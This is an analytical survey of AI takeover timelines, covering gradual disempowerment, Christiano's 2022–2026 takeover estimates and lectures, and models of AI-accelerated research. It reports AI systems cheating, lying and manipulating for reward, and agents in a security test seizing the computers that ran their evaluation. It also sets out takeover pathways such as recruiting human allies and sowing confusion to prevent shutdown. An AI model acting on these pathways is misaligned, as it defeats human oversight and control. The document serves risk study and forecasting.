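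None of this measures takeoff. The 75% figure compares progress that people still largely drive, so it is no reason to stretch the story's nine months to twelve. The August update moved the other way on takeoff. The model now includes the training runs that a company needs before it can benefit from improved software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update, also imposed a minimum of six months, in a quarter of his simulations, between AI that can do all coding and AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. He did this to allow for delays that no idealised model captures. Kokotajlo and Lifland again adjusted the model's takeoff to be faster.

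The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government steps in to slow it, a condition the earlier forecasts had left unclear. The new takeoff estimates therefore leave out the choices that shape the story's outcome, such as the committee's vote in October 2027 or China's offer of a treaty the following month. The group proposes ways to slow development in a separate work, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

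## Gradual disempowerment: years or decades without a takeover event

In AI 2027, officials lose control because they trust an AI that is secretly working against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control as completely without any AI plotting against them. Economies, cultures and governments give people roughly what they want, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, spend, believe and obey, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The paper argues that this second influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. It would disappear if AI could do the same things better or more cheaply.

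### What institutions need people for

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. People can buy what they want because other people or companies pay for their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. If AI can do those too, most income will no longer go to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want.

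Competition would push companies to hand work and decisions to AI even if their managers disliked it. A firm that required human approval for every investment would lose business to a firm that let AI make those decisions more quickly. Employers would also stop training people for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make those people easier to replace.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

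The argument about culture treats ideas and customs as competitors for survival. Until now, ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and pass ideas to one another, so a belief could keep spreading however much it harmed people. An early and nearly harmless case is "Sydney", an erratic personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

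Governments need people to pay taxes, staff their offices and enforce their orders. Even a dictator depends on police and soldiers who might refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less, and AI could put every government in that position. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and AI systems could patrol the streets and draft laws. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass and what existing ones meant. Revolution would become harder because automated police could predict unrest and stop it early.

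Kulveit and colleagues offer one hint about how slowly such dependence changes a government. They say that South Korea and Taiwan's investment in educating their people helped turn both into democracies after two generations. The reverse process may not take as long.

### How one loss speeds up another

The three systems might keep one another in check, since governments regulate companies and voters replace governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise spend money to loosen regulations and win public support, and then replace more workers.

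One remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would let people keep buying things but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. He expects many people living on a state income to become full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay them more would be their only way to get ahead.

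These connections alone don't explain why people would lose power, since a prosperous public could stay prosperous by electing governments that protect its income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes all three systems the same way. Companies, states and individuals each gain by handing work to AI, regardless of the effect on everyone else.

### No stated duration and an early start

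Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how long any of this would take. The closest they come is observing from history that such systems "can change radically in a matter of years".

The paper's only dates come from a quotation of the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He gave a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. He placed 80% of that probability between 2030 and 2040, and the last human deaths between 2040 and 2050. If the first range refers to the handover of control, extinction would follow zero to twenty years later, with a midpoint of ten. His statement doesn't date AGI, so the time between AGI and the handover can't be calculated from it.

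Disempowerment can begin before AI is human-level at every task. Kulveit and colleagues say people could lose their influence "without any single transformative advance", and employers can cut training as soon as they expect automation. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can already reduce people's control.

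In this scenario, human influence begins to erode years before human-level AI, but people probably lose control for good only once AI can do nearly all work, including policing and repairs. While some indispensable work still needs people, they can strike, refuse orders and demand high pay. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over more and more tasks until none are left. Wages rise at first and collapse only as full automation approaches, so workers would be getting richer for much of the interval, and the clearest warning would come late.

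### When no event marks the end

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a catastrophe decisive if an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event brings it down. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the same terms to loss of control, which they say could be instantaneous or take years.

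Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Companies have deployed AI rapidly since the late 2020s, nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone, and fake media have destroyed public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots and wars follow, and governments are too weak and suspicious to organise a recovery. The story implies a little over a decade from mass deployment to collapse. She offers it as a thought experiment and calls the time axis in her diagram of the two kinds of catastrophe "purely illustrative".

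Kasirzadeh's catastrophe can be dated to the blackout, although society must have lost its ability to recover at some earlier, unknown moment. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version that needs no trigger, so it has no such date. Shops could stay open and elections could go ahead throughout. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread over many systems, so there is also no single AI whose actions could be dated.

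The date of disempowerment also depends on who loses control and over what. Chin and colleagues point out that one group can lose control while another keeps it, and that a group can lose control over small matters without losing it over large ones. For example, a factory town might lose its influence years before a finance ministry does.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the decline in human influence with indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. They say it is an open research question which values would mark a point of no return.

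Suppose people direct 99% of an economy and AI systems direct 1%, and the part people direct grows by 3% a year.

| Growth of the part AI directs | Years until AI directs half | Years until AI directs 90% | Years until AI directs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 70 | 103 | 140 |
| 30% a year | 20 | 29 | 39 |
| 100% a year | 7 | 10 | 14 |

With 30% annual growth, two people who agree on every figure could date the loss of control about twenty years apart if they define it differently, because no particular event marks it. The part of the economy that people direct never shrinks in absolute terms, so relative disempowerment could look like prosperity.

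### The speed of adoption

The growth rate in the first column represents how fast companies, governments and households hand decisions to AI, and how fast laws and habits change to allow it. The interval here depends mainly on how people respond, whereas in scenarios with a takeover event it depends largely on research speed or the time needed to build robots. Kulveit and colleagues assume no sudden jump in AI's abilities, so a software intelligence explosion plays little part in their argument.

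Gradual disempowerment could take decades if AI spreads as slowly as people who regard it as a normal technology expect. Competition between countries could make it much faster. A country that gave up some of AI's benefits to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that didn't, and the most powerful economies would then be those where citizens had the least influence.

Fast research could shorten the interval in several ways. AI would sooner be able to do the last jobs that need people, including designing better robots, so workers would lose their leverage earlier. The gap between firms that let AI make decisions and firms that don't would widen, and lawmakers would have less time to react. In the example above, raising growth from 30% to 100% cuts the time until AI directs half the economy from twenty years to seven.

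### Owners, officials and AI advisers

The most detailed objections come from Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model that AI 2027's forecasters started from. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that wages may vanish but points out that people will still own the companies, chips and land. Whatever AI earns would then go to its owners, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems were paid wages, competition from new copies would push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left.

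Davidson argues that people with money would also shape culture, because they decide what sells. People harmed by AI-made content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were thriving. He doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response.

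He therefore expects a small group of people to end up with power. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is ten times more likely than a world in which developers solve technical alignment but every human still loses power. His objection is mostly about who gains power, and everyone else's loss of influence could be just as lasting and take just as long.

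One reply is that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. People who lose their savings today can earn more money, but without wages they might starve, so property rights would matter more. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, Duvenaud discussed how those rights could erode. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

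That example also suggests a slow and fairly comfortable decline. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett used the aristocracy to argue that a gradual and peaceful loss of relative power might be a good thing. Anyone who agrees with him will end the interval at absolute disempowerment, which may never come.

Defenders of the argument also compare future officials to the British monarch. The tax authority collects money in his name, though he has no say over it, and officials might likewise keep signing decisions made by AI. But the monarchy's loss of power looks more like a few decisive events followed by a long decline. English kings lost most of their power through a civil war, an execution and the overthrow of James II, and later monarchs gave up the rest knowing what could happen if they refused.

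Davidson also gives the best account of how people might fail to use honest advisers. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, spread over several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' models. People who hand more decisions to AI get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They come to prefer AI that flatters them, stop caring what happens twenty years ahead and treat warnings as insults. Cautious people can keep their share of wealth only by using the same systems, and fewer people remain cautious each year. No AI in this scenario seeks power. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though he still worries more about power-seeking AI.

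The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls the problem a major one even in worlds that avoid every sudden disaster, and says he knows of no good solution.

Davidson's remaining objection is that a slow process would give people time to study the problem as it developed and respond better than they could now, with AI's help. During those years, millions of AI systems thinking more than a hundred times faster than people could be working on alignment. They would probably solve it if they were honest, and if they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary takeover. Either way, AI might not stay only slightly misaligned for long.

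This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment could continue for decades alongside very fast AI research, but a much weaker one if research stays slow. The extra time helps only if people notice the problem while they still have leverage, and rising wages could hide it.

### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe a public that hardly fights back. He argues that all the feedback loops they describe make things worse, although organised resistance has repeatedly followed disruptive technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI, and AI threatens many skilled professionals who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.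 He expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost theirs to AI.

He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. European labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could each slow or redirect the spread of AI, so disempowerment might be well advanced in one place and hardly begun in another.

Resistance could lengthen the interval, reverse the process, or end the gradual phase abruptly in a revolt or a war. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, which could happen before anyone had built it.

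He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to make later revolts even harder. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while police and soldiers are human. If governments automate their security forces last, people could reverse the process during most of the interval, but if governments do so early, the point of no return could come while people still do much of the economy's work.

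## Paul Christiano: a ten-year window in 2023, a three-year warning in 2026

The kind of resistance Jedlička describes needs years in which people can see what they are losing. Paul Christiano has addressed several times whether they would get those years, and his answers cover much of the debate. In 2022 he argued against Yudkowsky's sudden takeover scenario. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

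Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings of its answers, which made modern chatbots possible. He founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what its developers intend, and from 2024 to 2026 he headed safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, but speaks only for himself about takeover.

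Some of Christiano's estimates start when AI reaches a certain level of ability, and others start on the day he made them. Neither the ten-year nor the three-year figure is an estimate of how long a takeover would last.

| Date | Estimate | Clock starts | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Years, possibly months | When AI has a large effect on the world | The world becomes unrecognisable |
| April 2023 | 22% | No window | AI takeover |
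| April 2023 | 20% within ten years | When AI makes human labour obsolete | Most people die |
| September 2026 | Possibly six months | When AI fully automates AI research | More algorithmic progress than in the past nine years |
| September 2026 | 4% within a year, 15% within three | That day | Catastrophic loss of control |
| November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year | That day | AI takeover |
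| November 2026 | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down | That day | Superintelligence |
| November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | No window | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can |

### Slower than Yudkowsky, but still fast

Christiano (2022) replied to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities the same month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, and accepted much of it. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that dangerous systems might exist soon, before most experts agreed that they were dangerous. He also thought the world might well respond badly even if everyone did agree.

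Christiano rejected the idea that a single failure would lead straight to everyone's death. Before any AI could build the self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's example, he expected weaker systems either to have killed people by more ordinary means or to have sped up human research enormously. He expected AI to improve AI by doing the same sort of research that people do, and to get better at it gradually, with no threshold at which self-improvement began. Because developers train AI to produce impressive results, he argued, training would select against systems that hid their abilities, and people would see slightly weaker versions at work first.

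Christiano's view was slow only in comparison with Yudkowsky's. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he also estimated how long AI would take to go from having a large effect on the world to making the world unrecognisable. He thought this was more likely to take years than decades, and that there was a real chance it would take months. He believed most intellectuals expected it to take far longer. Bostrom would have called this a moderate takeoff. The estimate covers a slightly different period from the one between human-level AI and disempowerment, because AI could have a large effect before it reaches human level, and people might lose control before or after the world becomes unrecognisable.

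A commenter on a later review, *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, suggested that both men could be partly right. AI might improve gradually and predictably until it could do research by itself, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupted it. The hard part would be to stop at a system that can do research but isn't yet much more competent than people, as anyone hoping to use such a system to develop defences would need to do. If the commenter is right, smooth progress up to human-level AI is poor evidence that the next stage will be smooth.

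### What the ten years in 2023 measured

In April 2023 Christiano published a list of probabilities in a post called "My views on 'doom'". They are easier to read as a tree, which is how readers redrew them in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*:

- He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. Of this, 15 points were for AI that people build, and 7 were for a takeover "some day further down the line" by smarter AI that the first systems build.
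- He gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points of it due to a takeover.
- He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within the same ten years, whether through a takeover or in some other way.

Christiano's 20% covers deaths at any time in the ten-year window, so it would be the same whether they all came in the first week or in the tenth year. Doctors use five-year survival rates in the same way, and a patient who dies in the first month counts the same as one who dies in the fifth year. The post is therefore not evidence that a takeover would take ten years.

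The takeover figure has no time window. The 15 points include any takeover that happens before human labour becomes obsolete, for which the interval would be negative, and the other 7 allow for a takeover long afterwards. These numbers can't be used to calculate an average interval.

Christiano's estimates depend on the end point. He thought a takeover about twice as likely as a takeover that kills most people within the ten-year window. So in about half of his takeover cases, most people are still alive when the window closes or have died of something else.

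Christiano separately estimated when powerful AI would arrive. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of their 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If early arrival made a takeover neither more nor less likely, the chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2030 and a takeover would follow at some point was 15% of 22%, or about 3%. Christiano didn't do this calculation, but it shows that his 2023 views implied little near-term danger, even though he already thought events could move quickly once powerful AI existed.

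### Six months after full automation

By September 2026, Christiano had changed his mind, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that AI might cause an irreversible loss of control in the "very near term". OpenAI had predicted that AI able to fully automate AI research might exist within 18 months. Christiano's own forecast ranged from several months to several years.

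In the same statement, Christiano came closest to giving a length for the interval itself. He wrote that once AI research is fully automated, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have since the Transformer appeared nearly a decade ago, and that the result might be superintelligence. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment methods.

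Christiano's statement implies progress at roughly 18 times the average pace since 2017, since nine years of progress would happen in six months. Aschenbrenner assumed a multiplier of ten, and AI 2027 uses 25 for the point when AI matches the best human AI researchers. Christiano's 18 isn't strictly comparable with either, because AI companies employed far more researchers in 2026 than in 2017. The pace that people could have kept up without AI's help had therefore probably risen, and the multiplier over that pace would be lower than 18. He also presented the six months as a possibility, and described the evidence for the feedback loop as very uncertain.

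If the loop runs that fast, superintelligence could follow full automation within about six months. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that people would probably lose control at some point during the process. The point of no return could therefore come before the six months are up.

### How Christiano expects a takeover to happen

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety, in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense would disempower humans but wouldn't require an attack or any deaths, though Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after.

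The first lecture dealt with motive. Developers train AI to get high scores, and systems increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, as Cotra's Alex did. Christiano's main example was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test and took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thought an attempted takeover would follow nearly the same course, except that the agents would also have to see people as obstacles and want full control.

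In the second lecture he explained why such an attempt might succeed. He expected AI to have advantages in hacking, persuasion and politics, drones and other robots, and new weapons, as well as in numbers and speed. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported him saying that, if progress since 2018 is a guide, within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster. Karnofsky had described hundreds of millions of copies that only matched human skill.

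He also explained why people might fail to switch the systems off. An AI working against a government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another. In his scenario, if the government then tried something drastic, such as shutting down data centres, an ordinary person couldn't tell whether the trouble came from the AI, from officials abusing it or from technology companies (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Any firm or country that gave up its AI would also be at a disadvantage against those that kept theirs.

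Most of this needs no new factories, because hacking and persuasion work through existing machines and institutions. Christiano told Patel that even an AI trained entirely in a data centre might have abilities that people had very little chance of matching. Robots and weapons would take longer unless the AI could use those that armies already own. Christiano's account therefore allows for a short interval before the point of no return and a much longer one before AI no longer needs people.

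Several of his figures concern how quickly AI could become strong enough to win. According to Gibbs, he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. That period starts from a weaker AI than the six months in his September statement, so it implies an even faster takeoff. Both figures are at the short end of his 2022 range, in which months were a real possibility and years were more likely.

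### Risk from today and time after human-level AI

Christiano counted most of the figures in the lectures from November 2026. Besides the high risk within three years, he saw "meaningful risk" within six to twelve months, and in the second lecture he spoke of six to eighteen months.

**time from today to takeover = time from today to human-level AI + interval after human-level AI**

If human-level AI didn't yet exist when Christiano spoke, a takeover by November 2027 would require both the arrival of human-level AI and the takeover to happen within a year, so the interval between them would be under twelve months. His estimate of about a 10% chance of takeover within the year would therefore imply at least the same chance of an interval that short. It gives no information about the other 90% of cases, in which human-level AI might arrive later, the interval might last decades, or AI might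 never take over.

Two forecasters can give the same 10% chance of AI takeover within a year but expect very different intervals between human-level AI and takeover. One thinks there is a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives within six months, and that it would always take over within six months of arriving. The other thinks human-level AI already exists and has a 10% chance of taking over each year, so the interval is more likely than not to exceed six years.

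Christiano's other estimates place him closer to the first forecaster. He told Patel that if nobody slowed down, there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and the risk of takeover was significantly more than 10%. If only a superintelligence could take over, then in more than 30% of the cases where it arrives within the year, takeover follows before the year ends. That share is calculated from his figures, and he may think that weaker systems could take over too. But it suggests that he gives substantial weight to an interval of months.

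People can't judge how much danger they are in today from a six-month interval unless they also know when it might start. In 2022 Christiano already thought the transformation might take only months, but he expected it to start later than he does now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that the world Christiano now describes is, apart from the timing, very close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016. Most of the change between Christiano's 2023 and 2026 figures probably comes from an earlier expected start, and a smaller part from a shorter interval.

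In the transcript, Christiano's coin flip is the chance of a takeover if AI is built as quickly and easily as possible, with no time limit. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported it as the chance of a takeover within the next three years. Christiano hoped the true chance was much lower because he didn't expect developers to go that fast, though he thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic government action. The coin flip is most similar to his 22% estimate from 2023, which also had no time limit but allowed for whatever precautions people would actually take.

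### Amodei's warning about the internet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar warning in September 2026. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, he thought within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet if companies did not spend more time on safeguards.

Like Christiano's three years, this date is counted from the day of the warning, so it doesn't give the time between human-level AI and the event. The event could even come before human-level AI, since a swarm needs only to be good at breaking into computers. The AI in Gwern's story did it before it matched the best people at most things.

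Taking over the internet is also a different event from disempowerment. In Gwern's story, the takeover of the internet decides the outcome. In the real world, people might cut off networks and rebuild them, at enormous expense, while still running their governments and armies. Amodei described what agents might be able to do, and gave no probability in the remarks The Korea Times reports. An interval to the point of no return would have to include the time the agents needed to turn control of computers into control of people, unless the first made the second inevitable.

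### Why Christiano changed his estimates

Christiano told Patel that his clearest mistake as a forecaster was to expect slower progress, and that this had been true even a year earlier. He gave more recent evidence in the lectures. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI did less than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and around 40% by November. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way.

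The freelance test is evidence about when human-level AI might arrive. The mathematics is more relevant to the interval between that point and disempowerment, because it shows how fast a field can move once AI does much of the research. It is an imperfect guide to machine learning, which Christiano conceded is messier and needs more computing power for experiments. He answered that machine learning also gets far more money and attention, since automating AI research is a main goal of the leading companies.

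He also relied on METR's November study of Anthropic, which found that the pace of AI progress there had roughly doubled. Because of the new evidence, he raised his estimate of the chance that progress would keep accelerating from 50% in September to about two thirds, though he called the data low-confidence.

At the average pace since 2018, the billions of superhuman systems were four years away, which puts them in late 2030, outside Christiano's three-year window. They would arrive within three years if progress ran a third faster, two years at double the pace, one year at four times the pace, and six months at eight times the pace. At ten years of progress in one, which he told Patel was possible, they would arrive in about five months. A takeover might need much weaker systems, and so less acceleration. The three-year warning requires progress only slightly faster than the old trend,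 while the six-to-twelve-month warning requires either a much larger speedup than METR measured or an AI that can take over before it outperforms people at everything.

### Who disagrees, and about what

Christiano doesn't claim to have a model behind his numbers. He told the Toronto audience that there is no comparable class of past events, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous". It found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but at levels too low to cause a loss of control.

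Mother Jones called Christiano's most urgent warning, of an overthrown government by May 2027, an outlier. It reported that most of the AI safety community expected such extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months. The magazine also described that community as small. Cotra, who now works at METR and has issued a similar warning, is married to Christiano, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

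Mother Jones describes sceptics of a runaway acceleration who accept that AI is already powerful but point out that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. AI also does better on simulated tests than in data on real work, and greater skill at AI research may not be enough to cause a runaway acceleration. OpenAI's measurements, published the same month, showed a much smaller speedup than METR's. If the sceptics are right, there could still be years between human-level AI and any loss of control, even if AI surpasses people in many fields.

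The gap in probabilities is smaller than the tone of the argument suggests. On 27 November, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, one of the better-informed doubters. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he agreed with Kokotajlo that the world needs a plan. Christiano's one in three within a single year is higher than Erdil's 20% over about two years, although Christiano's figure applies only if nobody slows down.

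Christiano argued that humanity might struggle to recover from an incident like the one at Hugging Face if it involved a far more capable model. An AI that had seized control of its own test scores would have a reason to protect that control, first from the company and then from everyone else. Mowshowitz shares most of Christiano's alarm and finds this plausible, but he suspects that many people won't believe it, and he lists ways the process could stop. The AI might get its reward and want nothing further, or decide that the risk wasn't worth taking. People might also notice while they could still undo the damage. Any of these would break the link between very fast AI research and a takeover, so even if superintelligence arrived on Christiano's schedule, a takeover could come much later or never.

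## How much AI speeds up AI research

The shortest intervals in these scenarios require AI research to become much faster once AI does it. Aschenbrenner assumed a tenfold speedup, and AI 2027's forecasters used speedups that rise from 5x to 2,000x. When they wrote, the only evidence was informal opinion and a few small surveys. By November 2026 there were measurements from inside two AI companies, and estimates of the speedup ranged from slightly above 1x to about 2x.

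These estimates describe AI that helps human researchers, so they are mainly useful for predicting how soon human-level AI will arrive. The time between human-level AI and human disempowerment depends on how the speedup grows as AI takes over the rest of the research, and forecasters still rely on theory to estimate that growth.

### A speedup that begins before human-level AI

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff, AI speeds up AI research more as it does a larger share of the work. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a coding tool does 1% of the work of building a new AI, later systems do 5% and then 50%, and AGI by definition does all of it. Because of this growing speedup, the model estimates that AI will take three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them, and another year or less to reach superintelligence. The percentages describe what AI is able to do, even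 if no business has yet connected it to the tools it needs.

AI could go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them in three years without a dramatic speedup in research. Suppose this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms). At the growth rates Aschenbrenner used, where chips and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude a year, that increase takes four years without any help from AI. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress on average, it takes two years and eight months.

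Davidson expects a faster takeoff if training AGI takes less compute, because a company can then cross much of the gap by buying more chips. If training takes far more compute, the company may already be spending nearly all it can when it reaches the gap.

### When software progress feeds itself

In a software intelligence explosion, better software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI, and the extra copies improve the software further. Progress keeps accelerating only if the AI workforce grows faster than good ideas get harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, expressed this condition as a single number.

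**r = the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort**

Software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of equal ability. Cumulative research effort is all the work that people and AI have ever put into improving it. Suppose the total so far is 100 units, and AI now does all the research:

- If r is 1, the next doubling of software takes another 100 units, which brings the total to 200. The doubling after that takes 200 units, but twice as many copies are working, so it takes the same time.
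- If r is 2, the total has to grow by only 41% for software to double. The next doubling takes 41 units and the one after it 59. Twice the workforce finishes that in about 0.7 times as long.
- If r is ½, the total has to quadruple. The next doubling takes 300 units and the one after it 1,200, so twice the workforce needs twice as long.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Converting this to calendar time also requires the initial speed. In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that full automation would at first make software improve 2 to 32 times as fast, with a middle value of 8. At Aschenbrenner's trend rate, software doubles about every seven months, so a speedup of 8 would shorten the first doubling to about one month. The table starts from that figure.

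| r | Each doubling takes | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the last | 16 months | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 2 months | 2 years |
| 1 | the same time | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 days | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1 week | 3 months |

Ten doublings of software efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain, would take six years at Aschenbrenner's trend rate. If r is slightly below 1, they would take only two years, because the initial speedup is large and fades slowly. An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway acceleration but not a short interval. The initial speedup affects the length of the interval about as much as r does.

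Davidson and Houlden assumed that r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, which AI 2027's forecasters thought too low. Within that range, AI-driven software progress could die out or accelerate sharply. They also assumed that r falls as software approaches the limits of efficiency. They gave a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than three years of overall AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Overall progress includes the usual contribution from extra chips, so three years of it is about six years of software progress. By Aschenbrenner's own trend rates, his 100,000-fold gain within a year is about five years of overall progress, which is between those two thresholds.

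*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition, a "recursive reproduction number" that must exceed 1 for improvements to compound from one generation of AI to the next. This number also depends on how well a discovery carries over into the next model. If a company finds a better training method just after starting a three-month training run, it may have to wait for the next run to use it. The model makes the 2026 data harder to interpret, because an AI company could cross the threshold before anyone sees acceleration, or make rapid progress for other reasons without crossing it.

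In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the METR economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors tried to estimate how strongly AI progress now feeds back into itself. Whether the feedback grows or fades depends on a product of elasticities, each of which measures how much one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. As an illustration, suppose that a 10% improvement in AI raises useful research labour by 8%, and that each 1% of extra labour raises progress by 0.5%. The product is then 0.4, so the original 10% improvement leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and the effect fades. If the product were above 1, the effect would grow with each round.

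Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback loops are currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also suggest that an AI might become very good at the measurable parts of AI research without getting much better at other economic work. A software intelligence explosion could then end with a system that is superhuman at improving benchmark scores but not ready for a takeover.

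### The part AI doesn't speed up

The main objection to very large multipliers is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that puts Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip into general form. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, then

**speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

If AI does half the work instantly, the job goes twice as fast. If it does 90%, the job goes ten times as fast, and if it does 99%, a hundred times as fast. The 250-fold speedup in AI 2027 would require AI to speed up more than 99.6% of the work.

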